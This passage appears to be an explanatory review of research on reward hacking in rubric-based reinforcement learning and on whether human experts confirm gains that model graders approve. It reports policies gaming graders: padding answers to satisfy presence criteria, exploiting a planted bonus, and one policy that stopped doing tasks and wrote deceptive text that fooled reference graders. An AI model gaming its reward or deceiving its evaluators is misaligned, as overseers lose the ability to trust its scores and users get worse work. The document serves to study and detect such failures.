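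The researchers also found a signal that tracks the panel's score without an outside grader. They computed it from the probabilities the policy assigns to its own answers.

### When the rubric leaves out the faults

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether an incomplete rubric can reward bad work even when the grader applies it correctly. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not.

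These two majorities came mostly from the same requests. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 of the 500 requests, and on 304 of those, grading with the rubric favored the trained model while grading without it favored the untrained one. The two methods agreed on only 28% of the 432, far below the 50% expected if each had picked winners at random.

The rubric-free graders also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average scores for the medical test requests, and the last column shows the change on HealthBench's requests.

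| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It covered more, but it also contained more false claims and more unrequested material.

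Rubric-free graders preferred the untrained model in all four main runs. The strong grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it more in science. In the best case, the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

#### Rewarding presence

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The researchers had a model sort 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

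Criteria on errors and unwanted content carried little weight, so the policy had few points to lose by failing them. Its progress on presence criteria raised its score by about 13.4 points (0.902 × 14.9), while its decline on errors and unwanted content lowered it by less than 0.2 points (0.086 × 2.0). Failing every remaining criterion of that kind would have lowered the score by only another 4.3 points, still leaving a large net gain. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph that might satisfy a criterion is almost always worthwhile, even if the paragraph may be wrong. Disclaimers are the clearest example, as the policy went from meeting 25.6% of the criteria that asked for a safety disclaimer to meeting 60.4%.

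Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria were longer and made more false claims, but showing that the imbalance caused the decline would require changing the weights and training again, which the researchers did not do. The two grading methods disagreed less often on HealthBench's requests, where the rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. This hints that the weighting matters, but the requests differ as well as the rubrics.

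#### How neutral was the rubric-free verdict?

The reversal depends partly on the researchers' instructions to the rubric-free graders, which named the qualities in the table and said that a long answer with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the training had produced. Graders without that instruction might have scored those answers less harshly.

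Longer answers may also explain much of the drop in factual correctness. The score was based on the number of false claims, with one or two giving a 5 and three or four giving a 3. An answer three times as long will contain more false claims even if the same proportion of its claims are false. Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims barely changed. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims, along with more true ones. Clinicians would need to judge whether that makes the answer worse, and the study included no clinician judgments of these outputs.

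The reversal does weaken the same study's evidence from HealthBench. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain, so a rising score on it isn't independent proof that training with the strong grader worked. On HealthBench's own requests, the rubric-free graders rated the trained model slightly below the untrained one overall.

### Overrating, and a way to reduce it

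*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by another team with members at Scale AI, tracked the split between the two scores more closely and tried to prevent it. The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word, graded the models' responses to requests from outside the training data.

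In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's score and the reference score rose together until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues also measured the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training grader credits and the reference grader rejects. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of criteria and Claude credited 48.7%. This 39-point gap is the difference between the overclaim fraction, 41.5%, and the 2.5% of criteria that only Claude credited. Unlike the exploitation rate, the overclaim fraction includes mistakes that the grader was already making before training, so its growth is more informative than its level.

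A constant difference in strictness can't produce such a split, but a reference grader that became stricter as the policy's style changed could. Still, the outputs suggest the decline was real. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and the late science answers all hit the length limit.

The proposed remedy is to ignore a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time, while an answer that is good overall scores well whichever criteria remain. The table gives the reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

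| Run | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did little to raise the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have produced a model that scored 67.5%, ten points higher than the average late in the run with dropout. Stopping at the right time helps more than dropout, but it requires a reference grader during training, so dropout is most useful to developers who don't have one.

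The gains in medicine are also too small to rely on. Every configuration had a single run except the 4-billion-parameter medical policy trained with half the criteria dropped, which had two. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% for the run with the full rubric, so one showed a gain of three points and the other showed none. The seven-point gain in science for the larger policy is more convincing, though it also comes from one run.

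Dropout doesn't fix the rubric's omissions. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix them by having a model write bad answers that satisfy every criterion, then revising the rubric until it catches those answers. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 tests. A model also decides whether the answers are really bad, so the rubric would still miss faults that models overlook.

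### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which of the grader's errors the policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known error. Their training score was the grader's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or self-praise. They recorded the normal score separately, so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus instead of quality.

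They tried four features on two sets of requests, medicine and instruction following. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to get the bonus and the two scores diverged, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare in normal answers for the policy to learn its link to the bonus.

The policy found the bonus sooner when the favored feature already went with good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. In the instruction-following task, favored words had an odds ratio of 1.09 and the scores split at step 116, while self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53 and the scores split at step 478. If a feature accompanies good work, training makes it more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to find that the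 feature earns a reward by itself. Such a bias is also hard to catch in advance, because a grader that favors a feature of good work will mostly be right when it is validated on ordinary answers.

The experiment also shows that a general benchmark can fail to detect the damage. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on a test of following instructions. Training without a planted bias raised this to 33.3, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, which a model grades, the policy scored 10.3 before training, 8.5 after training without the bonus, and 10.5 after training with it. The Arena-Hard grader may also have given higher scores for self-praise.

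A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is cruder than the biases of real graders, which overlap and are usually weaker. The normal score also came from a model, Qwen3.5-27B, so it had unplanted biases that the experiment could not detect.

### When the policy misleads the reference grader

All of these tests assume that the reference grader can recognize exploitation when the training grader can't. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, found a case where the reference grader couldn't. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each grader.

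Policies trained with non-reasoning graders showed a familiar pattern, in which their training scores approached the maximum of 9 while their reference scores rose and then fell. A larger grader delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Both scores kept rising for policies trained with reasoning graders that had learned from the reference grader's reasoning.

The table compares the results to how well each grader agrees with the reference on a fixed set of answers. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like weighted kappa.

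| Training grader | Agreement with the reference | Policy's reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's reasoning | 0.860 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 0.859 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 0.893 | keeps rising |

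A grader's agreement on fixed answers did not predict whether training against it would lead to over-optimization. The grader with the highest agreement led to over-optimization, and the one with the lowest did not. Two graders with nearly equal agreement, 0.860 and 0.859, had opposite results.

When the researchers read the policies' outputs, they found that the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing the tasks and had learned to write deceptive text that earned high marks from the grader. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The reference scores alone had suggested that the reasoning graders solved the problem. The researchers rewrote the reference grader's instructions several times to add warnings about the pattern, but the grader still did not detect it.

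This probably happened because the training grader had learned the reference grader's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning, so a policy that exploited one could exploit the other. Mahmoud's panel is less exposed to this problem because the training graders did not learn from it. But GPT-4.1 had no part in this training either, and the trick worked on it as well. With GPT-4.1 as the grader on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, the small Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the two may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have. Policies built on two other models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

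A short experiment can also end before a policy discovers the most effective exploit. The reference scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly, apparently once the policies had found the strategy. The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues ended before step 500, although steps in different studies involve different amounts of training. Developers train far larger policies, and for much longer.

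This exploit was easy to recognize because anyone reading the outputs could see that the policy had not done what the user asked. But a lease memo with a legal error that every available grader accepts would look like good work to most readers.

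## When human experts re-examine work that graders approved, what do they find?

Experts usually confirm part of the gain. Specialists preferred research plans from a model trained against a rubric-based grader to the untrained model's plans 70% of the time. Experts were less positive about work improved in other ways. Four experts split over an analysis pipeline that three model graders clearly preferred, and software maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed every test.

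Only the research plans are a direct test of the training claim. Designing a pipeline and then having a model score it optimizes against the grader far less than training does. Code that passes a fixed test shows what the test misses, but not what training against a model grader would do.

### Measuring how much of a gain survives

The obvious measure compares the two improvements:

surviving share = gain that experts see / gain that the grader sees

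Suppose training raises the grader's average score for lease memos from 0.60 to 0.80. Property lawyers mark the old and new memos against the same rubric, without knowing which is which, and their average rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The surviving share is the lawyers' gain divided by the grader's, 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. A share of 1 means the experts see the whole gain, 0 means they see none of it, and a negative share means they think the work got worse. The lawyers' lower starting score doesn't affect the share, which depends only on the changes in score.

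When gains are measured as win rates, a low surviving share can come from inconsistent experts as well as from an exploited grader. Suppose every new memo is better than the old one, and a perfect grader prefers the new one every time, which is 50 points above an even split. Lawyers who can pick the better of two similar memos 70% of the time will prefer the new one in 70% of pairs, a gain of only 20 points. The surviving share is then 20/50, or 0.4, although the whole improvement is real.

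### Research plans after rubric training

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans. The rubrics for grading the plans came from 6,872 published machine-learning papers. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and wrote up to three tasks, each with a research goal, 15 grading items and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each task's grading items to ten and picked the best task from each paper.

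In one example, the goal is to build a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. Some of the grading items repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover things that the goal doesn't mention but the original researchers had needed, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The training grader was a frozen copy of the untrained model. Unlike the policy, it had access to the rubric. It credited a rubric item only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, which included being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. A plan longer than 750 words lost one point, enough to cancel the highest possible score.

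The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as a reference grader to detect over-optimization. After about step 120, the training grader's score kept rising but Claude's stopped rising with it, so they used the model from step 100. The experts therefore reviewed a model that the researchers had chosen because it hadn't yet started to over-optimize.

#### What the experts preferred

The reviewers were 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 goals, three reviewers compared the trained model's plan with the untrained model's, and they had 45 minutes for each comparison. The instructions described both plans only as AI-generated. In a pilot, the researchers caught one reviewer using a language model, so they added hidden instructions in white text to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot. Without such a precaution, reviewers can submit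 a model's judgments as their own, which can make the surviving share look too high.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, plus or minus 5.3 points. All three agreed on 33 of the 100 goals, favoring the trained model on 31 and the untrained one on two. This split adds little to the 70% figure. If each expert had voted independently with a 70% chance of choosing the trained model, all three would be expected to choose it on about 34 goals (100 × 0.7³) and the untrained model on about three (100 × 0.3³).

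GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also compared the two models' plans, probably on a larger set of goals. The table compares the average gain measured by these three graders with the gain measured by the experts.

| Measure | Graders' gain | Experts' gain | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the trained model, points above 50% | 14.7 | 20.0 | 1.36 |
| Average score out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
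| Rubric items met, percentage points | 5.8 | 6.0 | 1.03 |

Depending on the measure, the experts saw about three-quarters (0.73) of the graders' gain or more than all of it. Each of the experts' average scores has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true value of the 0.73 share could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1. If the gains are compared as percentages of each group's starting score, the share is 0.36. The graders were strict and started at 25.6% of rubric items met, so a gain of 5.8 points was a 23% improvement. The experts were more lenient and started at 73.8%, so the gain they saw was an 8% improvement.

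None of these versions measures the share of the training reward that survives expert review. The three graders in the table served as references, and Goel and colleagues show the training grader's score only as a curve, and for other goals. But the results show that a gain measured by stronger graders can hold up well with experts.

Averaging the graders hides how much they disagreed. Gemini preferred the trained model's plan 80.0% of the time, GPT-5 62.2% and Claude 51.8%. Gemini's figure alone would give a surviving share of 20/30, or 0.67. Claude's would give 20/1.8, or 11, but the ratio is meaningless when a grader finds almost no gain.

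The graders were also unreliable on individual goals. GPT-5 matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, and Claude matched it 50.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. Judging from these kappas, the majority favored the trained model's plan on about 74% of goals, so an assessor who always chose that plan would have matched the experts about as often as GPT-5 did. Claude, which agreed with the experts least, was the grader used to decide when to stop training, although for that purpose it scored plans against the rubrics.

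#### Better plans that are harder to carry out

The experts also compared the plans on particular qualities.

| Quality | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

During training, the plans' cost-efficiency scores rose under the training grader but fell under Claude, the reference grader. When experts later judged feasibility, which covers unnecessary steps and complexity, they mostly preferred the untrained model's plans. This is one of the few cases in which a reference grader's scores indicated a specific problem during training and human experts later confirmed it.

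Experts reviewed only the machine-learning plans. Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight other broad subject areas, and the graders' rubric scores rose by a relative 14% and 12%. But when the same graders compared whole plans, on average they preferred the trained model's 52.8% of the time in medicine and 50.0% for the preprints. Claude preferred the untrained model's plans more than 70% of the time in both. Machine learning was the field where the graders' overall preferences also favored the trained model, so we can't infer from the experts' approval there what physicians would think of the medical plans.

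### Medicine and law

Published gains from rubric training in medicine are mostly measured on benchmarks. Physicians have contributed mainly by improving the rubrics. *ClinAlign* (2026) had physicians edit machine-drafted rubrics. Training with the edited rubrics gave better results than training with the drafts on HealthBench and Arena-Hard, both of which use model graders.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) had three language models propose grading criteria and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, working blind, rated these criteria as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. A policy trained with the three-model criteria scored 39.0 on the hard version of HealthBench, while a rival method scored 37.3 with more than five times as many training examples. However, the experts assessed only the criteria, not the policy's answers.

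The medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues met more criteria than the untrained model but made more false claims. A physician could find every criterion relevant and still prefer the untrained model's answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same concern in its title, and its medical experiments also relied on public benchmarks, with no human subjects.

In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether graders that do well on its comparisons also choose better answers in use. Each grader picked one of four answers by Qwen3-4B, and the researchers scored the chosen answers on two legal test sets. Graders with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers. This helps in choosing a grader, but picking the best of four answers applies very little optimization pressure, and no lawyer compared the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

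*MENLO* (2025), which studies how natural a model's responses sound in 47 language varieties, used human raters to check a trained policy. The policy's reward came from graders trained on human ratings. The paper reports that the policy's responses improved, but that model graders tended to overestimate the improvement relative to human raters. The surviving share was therefore positive but below 1. Judging whether a reply sounds native requires fluency rather than professional training, so the result applies only loosely to a care plan or a legal memo.

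### A pipeline that graders liked more than experts did

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests a pipeline that takes a language model through several steps as it analyzes a collection of documents. The model must identify hidden assumptions, look for what is missing, find patterns and argue against its own conclusions. The researchers compared this pipeline, which involved no model training, with a model that analyzed the documents in one pass. The 758 documents came from machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy.

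Graders from three model families scored the pipeline higher in every field. Its advantage ranged from 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, from 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and from 7.6% to 26.9% with GLM-5, an open model. Graders from two families also compared the analyses without scoring criteria and rated the pipeline's better 96.2% of the time.

Four experts then judged the analyses blind:

- Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts.
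- One preferred the pipeline because its inferences went deeper.
- One found no meaningful difference.

If we count the undecided expert as half a vote, the pipeline won 1.5 of the four votes, or 37.5%. That is 12.5 points below an even split, whereas the graders put it 46.2 points above, so the surviving share is −0.27. This number is far too uncertain to use because only three experts expressed a preference, and one vote out of three is compatible with anything from 1% to 91% of such experts preferring the pipeline.

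Even with only four people, the result is good evidence that experts weren't nearly as unanimous as the graders, but it doesn't show that most experts dislike the pipeline. If experts shared the graders' 96.2% preference for the pipeline, the chance of at most one of three choosing it would be about 0.4%. If 75% of experts preferred it, the chance would be about 16%, which isn't unusual.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the count. The graders gave the pipeline its best marks for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simple version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. The researchers conclude that model graders reward stating things explicitly, while practitioners want information they don't already have. For example, a hand surgeon doesn't need to be told that a study of tendon repair assumes patients will do their exercises,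 but a medical student might, so a panel of students could have agreed with the graders.

*Savaal* (2025), a pipeline that writes quiz questions about long documents, had a better reception. For testing depth of understanding of short conference papers, more of its 55 experts preferred its questions than preferred those from a simple prompt, but they had no preference on usability or the quality of the answer choices. GPT-4o also slightly favored Savaal, but it judged individual questions poorly. It rarely gave a bad mark, and extensive work on its instructions didn't bring it closer to the experts. GPT-4o is an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about current graders.

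### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, known as a pull request, and a program runs tests on it. No language model does the grading, so the results are free of a model grader's biases, but the tests can miss problems they weren't written to check.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 pull requests by five models (METR, 2026). Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The pull requests covered 95 problems from three projects, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code.

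The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written code by 0.68. This roughly corrects for the experts' inconsistency, but it assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change as a good human-written one.

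On average, 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, based on the number of passing changes for each model. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points lower, or about 32%. So even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the code that passed.

The same data give a surviving share for progress between models. A straight line through the five pass rates rises by about 28 points a year, and METR found that the maintainers' adjusted rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, so the surviving share is (28 − 9.6)/28, or about 0.66. With five models and a standard error of 5.5 points on the difference, the share could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 1. Leaving out GPT-5, which wasn't the leading model when it was released, shrinks the difference to 4.1 points a year. In one project, scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the test score.

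#### The share changes from one model to the next

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more of the 95 problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its code. Many of its attempts now passed the tests but failed on code quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more problems than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. A developer who measured the surviving share would have found almost zero between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and might have found more than 1 between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

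The maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. Better tests could in principle have caught these serious faults. Maintainers can ask a human contributor to fix a verbose change, whereas the models got one attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and newer models have since overtaken all five.

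Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in a pull request are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR looked for this error and found it in only one of 27 problems. With such a small sample, the true rate could be nearly a fifth, and the gap between the tests and the maintainers would then be smaller than it looks.

### Writing the maintainers' standard into the grader

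The software company Cognition tried to close this gap with FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and decided what a change needed for them to accept it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They spent over 40 hours on each task.

Each task has a weighted rubric, and some criteria are blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, however well it does on the rest. The grading combines several kinds of check:

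- Ordinary tests check that the change solves the problem.
- The model's own tests have to fail on the original, faulty code. A test that passes on the faulty code can't have detected the fault.
- Limits on the number of lines and on which files may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model adapts the tests when a valid solution uses different names from the ones the test's author expected.
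- A language model reads the change and grades its quality.

In one task, a model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would be separated from the others, and the maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the code.

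Task writers checked for loopholes by trying to pass each task with a deliberately bad solution and to fail it with a good one. It is sensible to look for a grader's errors before any model has an incentive to exploit them. When the test came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

It is still unclear whether maintainers would accept the changes that now pass. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors, but their announcement describes this once as fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and once as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Both descriptions rest on the company's own analysis. Unlike METR's study, the announcement gives no acceptance rate from maintainers reviewing new solutions blind, so readers can't compute the share of passing solutions that maintainers would accept. METR's 68% baseline also suggests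 that another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers.

Models can also pass by looking up the answer on the internet. Version 1.1 gives these runs a zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A maintainer who saw only the finished code might well accept it, so expert review of the output wouldn't catch this.

### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

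In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked each paper's authors to review the result. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing time for experiments and $3,000 of model use for each paper.

The model completed the engineering without help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticized the choice of data, the writing, and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

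These papers hadn't fooled most of the model graders. The agent could have a separate copy of the model review its drafts, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews also identified many of the faults that the authors later found. For one paper, both the model reviewer and the human reviewer objected that the traits under study looked hand-picked. But the model reviewer listed this among many minor complaints, and the agent added caveats instead of starting again with better data.

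An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Consulting several graders doesn't protect against a lenient one if the agent can choose which to rely on.

The surviving share can't be calculated here because the authors reviewed only the finished papers, so nobody knows whether they would have seen any improvement over the first drafts. The authors agreed with the agent's own reviewer, but that doesn't prove the reviewer was good. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions, though the faults they describe are hard to attribute to bias.

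Blind reviewers have sometimes been more favorable. Kirgis and colleagues mention that one of three manuscripts by an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. That is a success, but the workshop's standard was lower than the main conference's, and acceptances are hard to interpret when a developer doesn't disclose how many papers it submitted.

### What separates the gains that survived

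The improvements that experts confirmed were mostly in qualities the grader could check. The research plans improved most at meeting requirements, which the rubrics covered item by item, and got worse on feasibility, which the training grader judged badly. The SWE-bench tests checked whether code worked but not whether it was readable, and many changes failed on readability. The overall share of approved work that survives expert review averages over these differences, so a developer would learn more from a separate figure for each quality.

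The reader the experts had in mind may matter as much. The machine-learning experts rated how useful each research plan would be to an average graduate student, who benefits from having the confounders and controls spelled out. The reviewers of the structured pipeline valued what was new to them as specialists, and some found such detail tedious. If the machine-learning experts had rated the plans for their own use, the 70% might have been lower.

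The research planner's training was also unusually restrained. Plans couldn't exceed 750 words, while the answers from Mahmoud's medical policy nearly tripled in length. Training also stopped before the reference grader's scores diverged from the training grader's. Both precautions probably helped, but no expert has compared plans from models trained with and without them. The researchers could test the effect of stopping early by asking the same experts to compare plans from step 100 with plans from later in the run, when the training grader's score was higher but Claude's was not.

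## Can experts still serve as the standard?

Experts can still serve as the standard when the evidence in front of them settles the question. When it doesn't, they often disagree so much that one expert's verdict can't show whether a grader has gone wrong. In at least one field, experts also prefer the models' answers to their colleagues'.

Experts sometimes agree closely with each other. In the security paper *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students separately judged whether reported software flaws matched the documented evidence of known vulnerabilities. They agreed on all 50 findings in the sample, and the model grader matched them on 48. GDPval's experts, who compared whole pieces of work, agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and assessors in other fields have agreed even less often.

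### Three graders and three law students

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 apply the European Court of Human Rights' four-step test to the facts of the court's freedom-of-expression cases. The steps include deciding whether the state's interference was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated the comprehensiveness of GPT-5.4's analysis at each step from 1 to 5, with the court's own reasoning beside it. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated the analysis in the same way.

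The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa and is negative when agreement is worse than chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the graders and 0.09 among the students. Yet each grader's scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

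The students' average is a poor standard, though, and it limits how well any grader could do. If the scores of k assessors correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their average is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we treat the students' alpha of 0.09 as r, the average of three students has a reliability of 0.23. Even a perfect grader could then correlate with that average at only √0.23, or 0.48, and a fourth student like the other three would correlate at about 0.14. By this estimate, every grader followed the students' average at least as well as another student would have. But alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, so the true r is probably higher than 0.09, and the estimate may make the graders look better than they were. Even so, the result doesn't show that the graders were worse than a student.

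Most of the students' ratings were 4s and 5s, which also lowers alpha because the ratings vary so little. The students were within a point of each other on 87% of ratings. On conciseness, the graders' alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11, so the graders were more consistent than the students on only one of the two scales.

### A grader that agrees with experts more than they do with each other

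*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 questions about European business decisions, which 47 professionals wrote from cases they had handled. Six models answered every question. Two experts judged each answer without knowing which model wrote it, using a rubric, a checklist for that question and a direct ranking. Judging all six answers to one question took about five hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same answers in the same three ways.

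The table compares their rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two assessors put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means the two assessors ordered 67% of pairs the same way.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | DeepSeek and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 |
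| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Arnal and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's higher correlation is an artifact of its more extreme scores, and they warn against concluding from it that DeepSeek represents the average expert better than another expert does. On the five-point rubric, the experts' averages ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, while DeepSeek's ran from 2.72 to 4.54.

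More extreme scores can't raise tau by themselves, because tau depends only on the order. But wide gaps between the models' averages may mean that DeepSeek put the models in much the same order on every question, which would raise tau. If a grader ignored the answers and always listed the six models in their overall order, its list would have a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with a typical expert's ranking, judging by the average ranks the experts gave the models. That is a tau of roughly 0.4, so the list would match an expert better than a second expert did.

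Much of DeepSeek's advantage could come from recognizing which models are usually stronger. Such a grader would be least reliable when a strong model gives a bad answer, and it would be of little use in training, where all the answers come from one policy. Comparing DeepSeek with the experts on several answers by the same model would test this explanation. The pattern also appears outside business questions. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of machine counseling, a Gemini 3 grader agreed more with each of two human raters (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.88) than the raters agreed with each other (0.68), and the grader's scores again had the widest spread.

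### What a law professor's preference measures

For the Stanford-led study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of them. Each professor answered ten questions that a colleague had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the course textbook, each answered all 40. In 2,918 blinded comparisons, the professors then chose the answer they would rather give a student.

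The sixteen professors chose a model's answer over a colleague's 75% of the time. All of them favored the models, and the narrowest margin was 56% to 44%. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers. Length and other features of style explained only part of the preference.

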